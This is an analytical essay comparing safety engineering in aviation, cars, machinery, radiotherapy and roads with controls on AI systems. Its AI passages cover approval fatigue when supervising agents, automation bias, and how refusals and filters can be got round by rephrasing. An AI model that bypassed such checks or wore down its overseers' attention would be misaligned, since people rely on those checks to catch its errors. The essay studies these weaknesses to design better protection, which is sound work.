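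Boeing used a simulator to test its assumption that pilots would respond correctly to MCAS. It moved the aircraft's tail surface as MCAS would, but did not simulate the failed sensor. On the real flights, the same false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first. On the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last ones only partly.

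On that aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, cut the power to the motor and flown on by hand to their destination. Pilots could therefore survive the failure, but the NTSB found that crews' responses differed across the three flights and did not match what Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger, and that the FAA develop ways to check assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had already noted that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

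### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers and controls a car's speed but requires the driver to supervise constantly. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, spent nearly three years investigating whether drivers did so.

Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. Fortune (2022) reported that in many of the crashes drivers had done this and still failed to act. In crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicle ahead for eight seconds, on average, before they hit it. Tesla's rule used hands on the wheel as a proxy for attention, but drivers could comply without paying attention. Some also cheated. According to InsideEVs, an orange jammed into the steering wheel of an older Tesla could make the car register a driver's hands. Tesla addressed this in later models.

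In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three categories. Only one category was defined by an attentive driver having had time to respond, so the 467 crashes cannot all be attributed to inattention. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and judged that the system's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient given that it needs constant supervision. These counts do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because they include no comparison with cars driven without it.

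In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, according to Quartz. The company told the regulator that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It responded with a software update meant to improve those controls and show drivers more clearly which mode the car was in.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but opened a new query into whether the remedy worked, because some cars had crashed after receiving the update and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. In 2026 it stepped up a separate investigation into whether Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system, fails to warn drivers when glare or dust impairs its cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact, when even a careful driver could do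 little.

### Rare behaviour among a billion users

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in 10,000 does something dangerous in a given week, that is 120,000 people. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 90% chance of including none of these people, so the developer could easily release the product without having seen the behaviour.

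Some measured rates are higher than one in 10,000. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 1.2 billion users, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The rate may also have changed since 2025. Talking to a chatbot while in distress is not blameworthy misuse. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can foresee it, and a bad answer could do the user serious harm.

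Malicious users may be much rarer than users who make mistakes. If one user in a million wants to do serious harm, that is 1,200 people a week. But counting malicious users is a poorer way to measure danger than counting mistakes, because attackers adapt and one successful attack may matter more than thousands of ordinary errors.

### The human supervisor

Developers often respond to these worries by having a person check the AI's work. This makes safety depend on correct use again, since the person has to pay attention and notice errors. Roscoe mentions the common observation that people are "poor watchkeepers", which led engineers to design machines that monitor their operators. Supervising an AI system reverses this by having the person monitor the machine.

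Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. In *The imperative of AI guardrails*, a commentary for Federal News Network, former US Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley argues that people understand a situation less well when an AI system handles it for them, and then struggle to take over when the system fails. The commentary includes no measurements, but a recent experiment does.

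In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw correct suggestions from a language model. The others saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and were free to ignore them. The doctors who saw only correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for the others.

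The trial was small, and most people would stop using an assistant that was wrong in half of all cases. The second group also received three misleading suggestions in place of three correct ones, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from the errors with the loss of correct advice. It does not show how much worse the errors made the doctors than having no assistant. It does show that these doctors did not reliably catch and correct the errors, despite their training.

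Approval fatigue is a related problem. Many agents ask for permission before acting, and users who receive a constant stream of harmless requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of its permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, since that many requests may well have deserved approval. A better measure would be how often users approve harmful requests that testers have planted among ordinary ones.

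Careful reading is hard to sustain, and users have less reason to stay alert as an agent becomes more reliable. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests for approval a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and each takes 20 seconds to check properly. On average, the user will see one harmful request every 20 days and spend more than five and a half hours reading to find it. A user who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. If the agent improves until only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user must read for about 56 hours to find one.

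Experienced users may supervise agents differently from new users. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be a better use of people's attention, but it works only if they can stop an action in time or undo it afterwards, which may not be possible when an agent deletes a database or completes a payment.

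### Would training and warnings be enough?

One objection is that makers should teach people to use products properly instead of designing for those who don't. Training does help in many fields, such as aviation. It works best when misuse comes from mistaken beliefs, because someone who learns what a product cannot do may stop relying on it for that.

Training is less effective against slips. The crews who retracted their wheels already knew which control was which and intended to use the right one. If Roscoe's account is correct, the C-47's cockpit layout kept copilots from making this error. People who take shortcuts usually know the rule too. The driver who jams an orange into the steering wheel knows that drivers are supposed to keep their hands on it. A warning may even help a malicious user, since it describes what the product can do.

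The objection is stronger for a product with few users, because the maker or employer can choose them. In *Lectures on Men and Machines* (1947), Chapanis, Garner and colleagues explain that air forces could once pick exceptional pilots to suit a difficult aircraft. Once they needed many more pilots, they could no longer be so selective, and the aircraft had to suit the people available. The maker of a chatbot with over a billion users has far less ability to choose them. Even if training reached every user and prevented nine in ten dangerous uses, 12,000 of the 120,000 people a week in the earlier example would remain.

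Warnings are generally the weakest protective measure, and the 737 MAX shows how little they can achieve even with professional users. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on what to do if a false sensor reading set off MCAS. It emphasised that pilots should cut the power to the motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure. Flight recorder data suggest that they cut the power, but that it was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The NTSB report does not judge the pilots, who were also pulling hard on the controls to hold the aircraft level. By the time the report came out, Boeing had developed new MCAS software with "additional layers of protection".

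## The order of preference among protective measures

Safety engineers would generally rather change a product, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS, than instruct its users. They follow a hierarchy of controls, which ranks protective measures from removing the hazard down to warning the user. EU law on high-risk AI systems uses much the same order.

### Three steps for machinery

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the order in ISO 12100, its basic standard for machine designers. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same three steps. That draft failed in a vote, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, and a new one went out for public comment in August 2026.

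A press that stamps metal parts could crush a hand. Its designer starts with inherently safe design, which means removing or reducing the hazard by changing the machine itself. The designer could limit the press to a harmless force or make its opening too narrow for a finger. If the work needs more force and a wider opening, the designer turns to safeguarding, such as a gate that stops the press when someone opens it. The last measure is information for use, which addresses the remaining risk through warnings, operating procedures and advice on training and protective equipment.

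ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) ranks the measures in this order because protection inherent in the machine's design will probably keep working, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed safeguards may fail or people may bypass them, and that users may not follow instructions. The standard gives no figures to support this.

The 2025 draft goes into more detail about why people get round safeguards. Designers have to consider whether a safeguard slows the work down, is hard to use or prevents a task altogether, since each gives users a reason to defeat it. They must also allow for training and protective equipment being less reliable than proven technical measures. ISO does not let them rely on the user's skill in place of a practicable technical measure.

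The order is a guide to what to try first, and most machines end up with measures from all three steps. After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is low enough and whether the new measure has created another hazard. ISO also expects the machine to remain useful, which rules out making a saw safe by removing its blade.

Malicious use fits less easily into this scheme. The draft leaves illegal misuse out of the risk assessment, apart from cyber threats that could affect safety. That is reasonable for a stamping press, because few people try to attack one, but the maker of a public chatbot has to consider attackers. Still, attackers strengthen the case for the order of preference, because they can ignore a warning and may word a request to get past a filter, but they can't use a capability the system lacks.

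### Who has to act

Workplace safety specialists use a longer version with five levels. The table applies it to a noisy air-powered tool and shows roughly where each level falls in ISO's three steps.

| Workplace level | Example | ISO step | Must the worker act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the product so that nobody needs the tool | Inherently safe design | No |
| Substitution | Use a quieter electric tool | Inherently safe design | No |
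| Engineering controls | Enclose the tool in a soundproof box | Safeguarding | Usually not |
| Administrative controls | Limit the hours each worker spends near it | Information for use | Yes |
| Personal protective equipment | Give workers ear protectors | Information for use | Yes |

Employers are mainly responsible for the bottom two levels. The tool's designer can only recommend these measures, so they correspond to information for use.

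The last column reflects the distinction between active and passive protection, which William Haddon, the American doctor who first headed the agency that became NHTSA, popularised in injury prevention. Active protection works only if the person does something each time, such as fastening a seat belt, while passive protection, such as an airbag, works without any action from them. Haddon favoured passive measures where they were available, because people will sometimes forget an action they must repeat thousands of times.

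Haddon's question helps classify measures that look stronger than they are. When an AI agent asks for permission before deleting a file, the request protects the user only if the user reads it. It therefore shares the main weakness of a warning, even though it is built into the product like a safeguard. If the agent instead moves deleted files to a folder that it cannot empty, the user can recover them without having paid attention when they were deleted.

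### Four strategies from engineering

In 2008 the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson sorted protective measures from many branches of engineering into four strategies. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied them to AI. Varshney was mostly considering models that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

The strategies are easiest to see in physical objects. Inherently safe design excludes a hazard, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. Safety reserves provide extra capacity for unexpected conditions. A cable that carries one tonne but could hold five has a safety factor of five and a safety margin of four tonnes. A safe-fail (or fail-safe) device leaves the system harmless when something goes wrong. A dead man's switch, for example, stops a train if the driver lets go. Procedural safeguards include audits,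 training and posted warnings.

These categories don't exactly match ISO's. Varshney lists a boiler's safety valve as safe fail, while ISO's draft mentions pressure-limiting valves under inherently safe design, as a way to prevent overload. The name matters less than what the measure depends on, and the valve depends only on its own mechanism.

Varshney's argument starts from a limit of ordinary training, which usually minimizes a model's average error on the training data. This deals with risk in a narrow sense, where the probabilities are known, but not with uncertainty, where nobody knows how likely a situation is because the training data contain few examples of it or come from a different population. A model can have a low average error and still fail badly on the cases where someone gets hurt.

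For inherently safe design, Varshney proposed using models simple enough for a person to read and leaving out any input that does not cause the outcome. Someone who can read the model's rule may notice that it relies on a quirk of the data and remove that dependence. In a follow-up paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney and Alemzadeh added that explaining a complex model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses.

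Providing safety reserves means comparing models under the worst plausible conditions. Suppose a hospital group must choose between two diagnostic models, and 90% of the patients in its data come from hospital A.

| | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Average error | Worst gap from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model for each hospital | 2% | 10% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 10 points |
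| Model 2 | 3% | 12% | 3.9% | 2 points |

Ordinary training would favour model 1, which has the lower average error. But if the group does not know where it will use the model, model 2 is safer, because it is never more than two percentage points worse than the best available. Varshney expresses this as minimising the largest value of *R*(*h*, *θ*) − *R*\*(*θ*), where *h* is the model, *θ* is the unknown conditions, *R* is the model's expected error and *R*\* is the lowest error possible under those conditions. Dividing the two errors instead of subtracting them gives the equivalent of a safety factor.

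For safe fail, Varshney suggested letting a model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Developers often trigger this when a case lies close to the boundary between two categories, where the model's confidence is lowest. Varshney warned that this trigger is unreliable for cases unlike any in the training data. The boundary there is little more than a guess, so a case can lie far from it and still get the wrong answer. Varshney would therefore always send rare combinations of features to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh pointed out that human review takes time, so a system that must react in milliseconds can only stop in a reasonable way, like the train.

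The procedural safeguards were to design developers' tools carefully, so that non-specialists set up models correctly, and to publish code and data for outsiders to inspect.

### What still fits general-purpose models

Varshney's version of inherently safe design fits large language models worst. Such a model has far too many weights for anyone to read it as a rule, and its developer does not start from a short list of inputs from which those that aren't causes could be removed. Researchers try to work out what happens inside these models, but under Varshney and Alemzadeh's restriction, an explanation produced afterwards does not make the design inherently safe. The strategy still applies to the system around the model. A developer who does not give an agent a payment tool has excluded a hazard, as the airship builder did, and anyone can verify this by reading the agent's list of tools.

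The calculation behind safety reserves is also hard to apply to AI models, because it requires some description of the conditions a model might meet. Nobody can list the uses of a chatbot the way a hospital group can list its hospitals. A developer can still set a rougher reserve, for example by limiting an agent to half-hour jobs when tests show that it reliably handles jobs of up to an hour. Nobody knows how much protection that limit provides, which was much less of a problem with the cable.

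Handing a case to a person works well when the system can recognise which cases need it. The type of action is a more dependable trigger than the tone of an answer, because models can sound confident when they are wrong. An agent can be set to stop before every irreversible step.

Audits and warnings need the least adaptation. Publication is less straightforward than it was in 2016, because weights published for inspection are also available to people who want to misuse them.

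Varshney also divided applications into two types, a division that no longer works well. The strategies were meant for consequential uses such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors are serious and good data are often scarce. Applications such as choosing which news story to show first could rely on ordinary training, because errors did little harm and developers had billions of examples. A general-purpose chatbot belongs to both types. Most of its enormous number of users ask for harmless things, but the same model may also answer someone who is thinking about suicide, and its average performance across all conversations is a poor guide to how it will handle that one.

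### Controls outside and inside the model

The word "guardrail" obscures most of these distinctions. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) observe that people now use it for virtually any proposal to govern AI. In *New white paper* (2024), the University of York asks whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk. The piece introduces *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, in which the safety engineer John McDermid and colleagues call the metaphor misleading.

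That complaint is reasonable, because someone who pictures a steel barrier will expect more from a chatbot filter than it can deliver. A roadside barrier stands at an edge that everyone can see, and it works the same way for every car, whether or not the driver meant to leave the road. A filter has no visible edge to mark where it belongs, and it has to distinguish a novelist's question about poisons from a murderer's by the words alone.

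McDermid and colleagues separate extrinsic controls from intrinsic ones, and two of their cases help to show when an outside control is possible.

One example is a drone that may stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Engineers can measure that angle, and they know roughly where the danger begins for a given wing. A small separate program can therefore monitor the angle and lower the nose when it gets too steep, whatever the AI pilot is trying to do. The program needs no information about the drone's mission or how the AI reached its decision. It does need a working sensor, because a false reading of the angle can make it lower the nose when it shouldn't, as happened with MCAS.

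The other case is a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside rule can block a dose that would be dangerous for anyone, but it cannot easily catch a dose that is normal for most patients and wrong for a particular patient, because the right dose depends on the patient's condition and changes as the illness develops. To work out the right dose, a checker would need much the same medical judgement as the system it was checking. There is also no harmless default, since withholding a drug can kill the patient too. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the model, which can be trained to avoid abrupt changes in dose, for instance, and from the doctor who reads the recommendation.

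Intrinsic controls are easy to confuse with inherently safe design because both are part of the product. ISO prefers inherently safe design because it is likely to remain effective. A press with a weak motor cannot crush a hand, no matter how someone operates it. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons usually still contains the information, and a user may get it by rephrasing the question. The refusal is therefore a safeguard, even though it is part of the model, and it can fail like any other safeguard.

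McDermid and colleagues set out a hierarchy of controls for AI, but doubt whether human control should rank above controls inside the model. Their doubt seems justified, because a measure that depends on a trained and attentive person would come near the bottom of ISO's scheme, and even the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial did not reliably correct AI errors. But a person may have facts that the model lacks, such as that a patient reacted badly to the drug last year.

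Neither ranking will be right in every case. Human control should rank higher when decisions are few and the person has independent information and time to use it. A doctor choosing one patient's treatment may meet all these conditions. Someone approving an agent's fiftieth request of the day probably meets none of them, so a well-tested refusal built into the model may be the better protection in that case.

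### A worked example: refunds

Suppose an online shop lets its AI assistant issue refunds. The assistant receives 10,000 requests a month and normally pays out about $15,000 a day. Each month it wrongly grants 100 requests, 80 for $40 each and 20 for $500 each, which costs the shop $13,200.

The shop could remove the assistant's power to pay. The assistant would collect the details, and a member of staff would decide. No fault or clever message could then make the assistant send money. But at two minutes per request, the staff would spend about 333 hours a month on refunds. If they approved whatever the assistant recommended, the shop would still pay out $13,200. The assistant could also still promise a customer a refund that the shop does not owe.

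Capping the refunds the assistant can issue keeps most of the convenience. The payment service could reject any refund above $50 from the assistant and send the request to staff. ISO's draft classifies limiting a machine's force as inherently safe design, and a cap on money is the closest equivalent. If 500 requests a month exceed the cap, staff need about 17 hours to review them. If they catch all 20 large errors, the loss falls to $3,200.

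The cap does not prevent small errors, and customers may learn to work around it. Someone with a false claim for $500 could ask for ten refunds of $50. If everyone with a large false claim did this, the loss would return to $13,200, so the cap has to apply to the total for each order. The shop could add an overall limit of $20,000 a day, which would contain the loss from a sudden fault that paid everyone who asked, but would not catch a loss of $13,200 spread over a month. A malicious customer might also use up the daily limit on purpose and leave honest customers waiting.

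If a shop writes "never refund more than $50" only in its AI assistant's instructions, the limit depends on the model following them. The payment service can enforce the same limit whatever the model does.

Checking each refund is a form of safeguarding. Ordinary software can check the order record to confirm that the customer paid, has not already had a refund, is asking for no more than the price and will receive the money on the original card. If the records contradict half of the remaining false claims, the loss falls from $3,200 to $1,600. The other half involve facts that the records don't contain, such as whether a vase arrived broken. A second AI model could examine the customer's story and photographs, but if it is built on the same model as the assistant, both may accept the same false story. The software will also block refunds to some honest customers whose records are wrong.

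Finally, the shop could warn its staff that the assistant makes mistakes and tell them what to look for, such as many refunds going to one address. This costs very little, and an alert employee may spot a pattern that nobody wrote a rule for. But someone has to be looking, and the money has usually gone by the time they notice. If the shop did nothing else, most of the $13,200 would remain at risk.

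Removing the assistant's power to pay comes first in the order, but it isn't the best choice for this shop because it would take 333 hours of staff time a month, which costs about $6,700 at $20 an hour. The cap and the record check need about $330 of staff time and leave a loss of $1,600, plus the cost of running the software. In a shop with 200 requests a month, staff could decide all of them in under seven hours, so there would be little reason to give the assistant access to money.

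## What protective measures have achieved in other industries

The savings in the refund example are invented, but other industries have used protective measures long enough for researchers to measure their effects. Most of the results are favourable, although some protections did much less than their designers expected. The products studied also differ from AI systems in important ways.

### The Therac-25 and its predecessor

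The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of them in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

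The machine made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A cone-shaped filter weakened and evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each type of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at close to full strength.

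Manufacturers of radiation therapy machines traditionally used hardware interlocks, devices that physically keep the beam off unless the equipment is in position. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL left many of these out of its successor, the Therac-25, and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time a programming error made the software miss any change to the treatment type. She finished editing within the eight seconds, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500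 and 25,000 in less than a second. The overloaded sensors showed a dose that was too low, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, another patient at the clinic received a fatal overdose because of the same error.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the Therac-25 accidents and tested a Therac-20, an older machine that shared some of the same software. The Therac-20 had been blowing fuses and tripping breakers up to three times a week whenever new students started to use it. Borger found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug that had killed two people in Texas. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug only blew fuses.

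This is close to a natural experiment, because the same fault occurred with and without independent protection. But the machines also differed in other ways. The Therac-25 had a new type of accelerator and was designed from the start to depend on its computer, whereas the Therac-20's computer only added convenience to a machine that could work without one. Nobody counted how often the fault occurred on each machine, and Leveson and Turner trace only two of the six accidents to it. The comparison is good evidence that the interlocks stopped this fault from hurting anyone on the Therac-20, but it doesn't give a general success rate for interlocks.

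A different bug caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software used a counter to record whether it still had to check the turntable's position. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and zero meant that no check was needed. An operator pressed a button at exactly that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. An AECL manager said that changes the company had planned after the Texas accidents, but had not yet installed, would have prevented this one. AECL was judging its own repair, but the claim is plausible because one planned change was a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whichever bug caused it.

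An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose. But he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results.

The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the software bug. Blown fuses were a nuisance that nobody traced to the software until patients had died in accidents with the Therac-25. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in that machine without the same interlocks. A product's good safety record may depend on its protections, so it is weak evidence that the product would be safe without them.

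Trust in protections also did harm. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she was told in training about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. After an earlier accident in Ontario, AECL changed the switches that sensed the turntable's position and claimed that the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima relied on that claim when they decided that their first injured patient could not have received an overdose.

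### Designing roads for people who break the rules

In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term aim is that nobody dies or suffers lasting serious injury on the roads. In the Swedish Transport Administration's *How dreams can become reality*, the safety researcher Claes Tingvall recalls an earlier attitude. After a car hit a concrete foundation beside a road, the regional director decided to put up another just like it. He blamed the driver and thought removing the foundation would look like an admission of guilt.

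Vision Zero divides responsibility differently. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, set out its rule in three parts:

1. Designers of the road system are ultimately responsible for how safe it is.
2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If users break those rules through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if people get hurt, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

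Vision Zero is unusual in requiring designers to act even when a driver is at fault for breaking the rules. Compliance alone would also leave many deaths unprevented. *Vision Zero for system designers*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), cites Scandinavian research indicating that deaths would fall by only about 50% if everyone obeyed the road rules.

Tingvall and Haworth start from the forces a human body can survive and work back to the speed a road should allow.

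| Type of road | Possible long-term maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Cars may hit pedestrians | 30 km/h |
| Cars may hit each other from the side | 50 km/h |
| Cars may meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| No side or head-on collisions possible | Over 100 km/h |

A car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h carries about 2.8 times as much energy as one at 30 km/h. A city that wants faster traffic has to separate cars from pedestrians. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe junction may have more accidents than a less safe one, provided that none of them can cause serious lasting injury.

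Vision Zero still depends partly on how road users behave. The speeds in the table are for well-designed cars in which everyone wears a seat belt. Tingvall and Haworth thought it might be unrealistic to build safe roads for people who don't wear one, and suggested interlocks that would make drivers fasten their belts.

One of the policy's proposed ethical rules is that life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits. Taken literally, this would forbid weighing costs the way the online shop did when it chose to cap refunds. Sweden does not apply the rule that strictly, since it still has roads where cars can meet head-on at more than 70 km/h.

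### Barriers

Roadside guardrails and median barriers are among the most studied protections. Researchers have combined 232 estimates from 32 evaluations to find the typical effect of each.

| Barrier | Change in accident rate | Change in risk of death, given an accident | Combined effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail at the edge of the road | −27% | −44% | −59% |
| Barrier between opposing lanes | +30% | −20% | +4% |

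The last column multiplies the other two effects, for example 0.73 × 0.56 = 0.41 for guardrails. It is only a rough guide because the two effects come from partly different sets of studies. On these figures, edge guardrails save many lives, while median barriers make accidents less severe but more frequent, with little or no overall effect on deaths. Median barriers can add accidents because some drivers who hit them might have recovered on an empty strip of grass.

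Swedish engineers got much better results with median barriers on one type of road. From the late 1990s, they converted wide two-lane roads into three lanes, with the middle lane serving each direction in turn and a steel cable separating opposing traffic. Arne Carlsson's 2009 evaluation for VTI, the Swedish road research institute, found that deaths had fallen by roughly three-quarters. Drivers hit the cables often, but usually without serious injury. Sweden didn't choose these roads at random, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. The effect was probably large because head-on collisions had caused many of the deaths on these roads, and the cable prevents most of those collisions. A median barrier prevents far fewer deaths on a road where head-on collisions are already rare.

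Crash cushions, which absorb the impact when a car leaves the road, also seem to work well, but the estimate is less certain. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install crash cushions at fixed roadside features* lists a 69% reduction in fatal crashes into fixed objects, with an adjusted standard error of 28 percentage points, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

### Safety features in cars

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The estimate covers the combined effect of seat belts, airbags, stronger doors, electronic stability control and many other features.

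Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimate that safety features saved 40,099 lives in 2019. They attribute 27,723 of these to NHTSA's requirements and 12,376 to features that manufacturers installed voluntarily. The total is the better measure of what the protections achieved, because regulation accounts for only part of it.

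These estimates build on earlier work by Kahane, a NHTSA statistician. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* relies on comparisons between vehicles built just before and just after they gained a feature, which keeps most other differences small. A model then uses the actual deaths to calculate how many people would have died without the features.

NHTSA estimates that seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45% for front-seat car occupants. If 1,000 people died while wearing belts, about 1,818 (1,000 ÷ 0.55) would have died in the same crashes without them, so the belts saved about 818 people. The full model repeats this calculation for one feature after another and treats each feature's effectiveness as stable over time.

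Estimates of road deaths prevented depend on what the researcher assumes would have happened without the safety measures. Jensen, writing for the news service FairWarning, reported that the epidemiologist Leon Robertson had estimated 5.8 million deaths prevented from 1968 to 2015. Robertson's figure also covers measures to change behaviour, such as enforcement of drink-driving laws. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that an earlier NHTSA estimate left out such measures and changes to roads. The two totals therefore cover different sets of policies and aren't directly comparable.

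In the same earlier estimate, seat belts accounted for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half. This complicates Haddon's preference for passive protection, since a seat belt is an active measure. Simons and colleagues note that belt use rose dramatically over the 52 years they studied, so people gained more protection from equipment that cars already had. An active measure can be very effective, but persuading people to use it may take decades. By contrast, The Regulatory Review mentions antilock brakes among the features that did not reduce deaths.

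Protection was also good value. Simons and colleagues estimated that it cost $38 billion in 2019, which covers features in new cars and the extra fuel that all cars burned to carry the weight. They valued the benefits at $882 billion, or $193 billion without the value of quality of life. The higher figure values each prevented death at about $11.3 million, but even the lower one is about five times the cost.

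An estimated 36,640 people still died on American roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). If the 2019 estimate is roughly right and still applies, safety features prevent about as many road deaths as occur.

### Trains that pass red signals

In October 1999, a train driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit another train head-on, killing 31 people. Britain was already planning to fit the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train automatically, and had installed it widely by the end of 2003.

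At many signals, two transmitters on the track check the speed of approaching trains. If a train travels from one to the other too quickly while the signal is red, its brakes come on. Another set of transmitters at the signal applies the brakes to any train that passes it at red. The train may still run past the signal, but the aim is to stop it before it reaches a point where it could hit something.

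The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, estimated that the risk from trains passing red signals fell by about 90% compared with March 2001. Better driver training and other changes contributed to the fall, along with the braking system. For more than 20 years after Ladbroke Grove, no passenger on Britain's main lines died in a collision caused by a train passing a red signal. Such accidents were already rare, so this record is weaker evidence than the estimated fall in risk.

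The system has limits. Near Salisbury in 2021, leaves had made the rails so slippery that a train slid past a red signal with its brakes on and collided with another train. Some drivers have also assumed that an automatic stop was a false alarm, reset the system and carried on past the signal.

### Do protected people take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman raised the best-known objection to these protections in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers balance safety against other things they want, such as a shorter journey, so if a car protects them better in a crash, they may drive faster or less carefully. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and safety researchers usually call it risk compensation.

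Peltzman used American data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what the traffic death rate would have been without the safety features the government later required in cars. Engineering studies implied that deaths would be 20% higher without these features. But he found that the actual death rate was close to his prediction, so almost none of the expected benefit had appeared. Some of his data suggested that fewer people in cars had died but more pedestrians had, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

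This study has an important advantage over NHTSA's seat-belt calculation, which uses a figure for how well a belt protects someone in a crash and so cannot show whether belts make crashes more common. But Peltzman's conclusion depends on his prediction of what would have happened without regulation, and therefore on which trends he included and how he combined them. When John Graham and Steven Garber reanalysed the data in 1984, they found that under other plausible choices, the data showed regulation saving lives.

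The engineering studies implied that the safety features prevent one death in six. To cancel that benefit, drivers would need to have 20% more serious crashes. To cancel the benefit of a belt that reduces the risk of death by 45%, they would need to have 82% more. Partial compensation is therefore much more plausible than complete compensation. Pedestrians, however, get no protection from the driver's belt and are put at greater risk by any increase in crashes.

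Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the theory in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). American states had introduced seat-belt laws at different times, which let Cohen and Einav compare changes in belt use and deaths across states. A simple comparison could mislead, because people may wear belts more often where the roads are dangerous, so they concentrated on the changes in belt use that the laws had produced.

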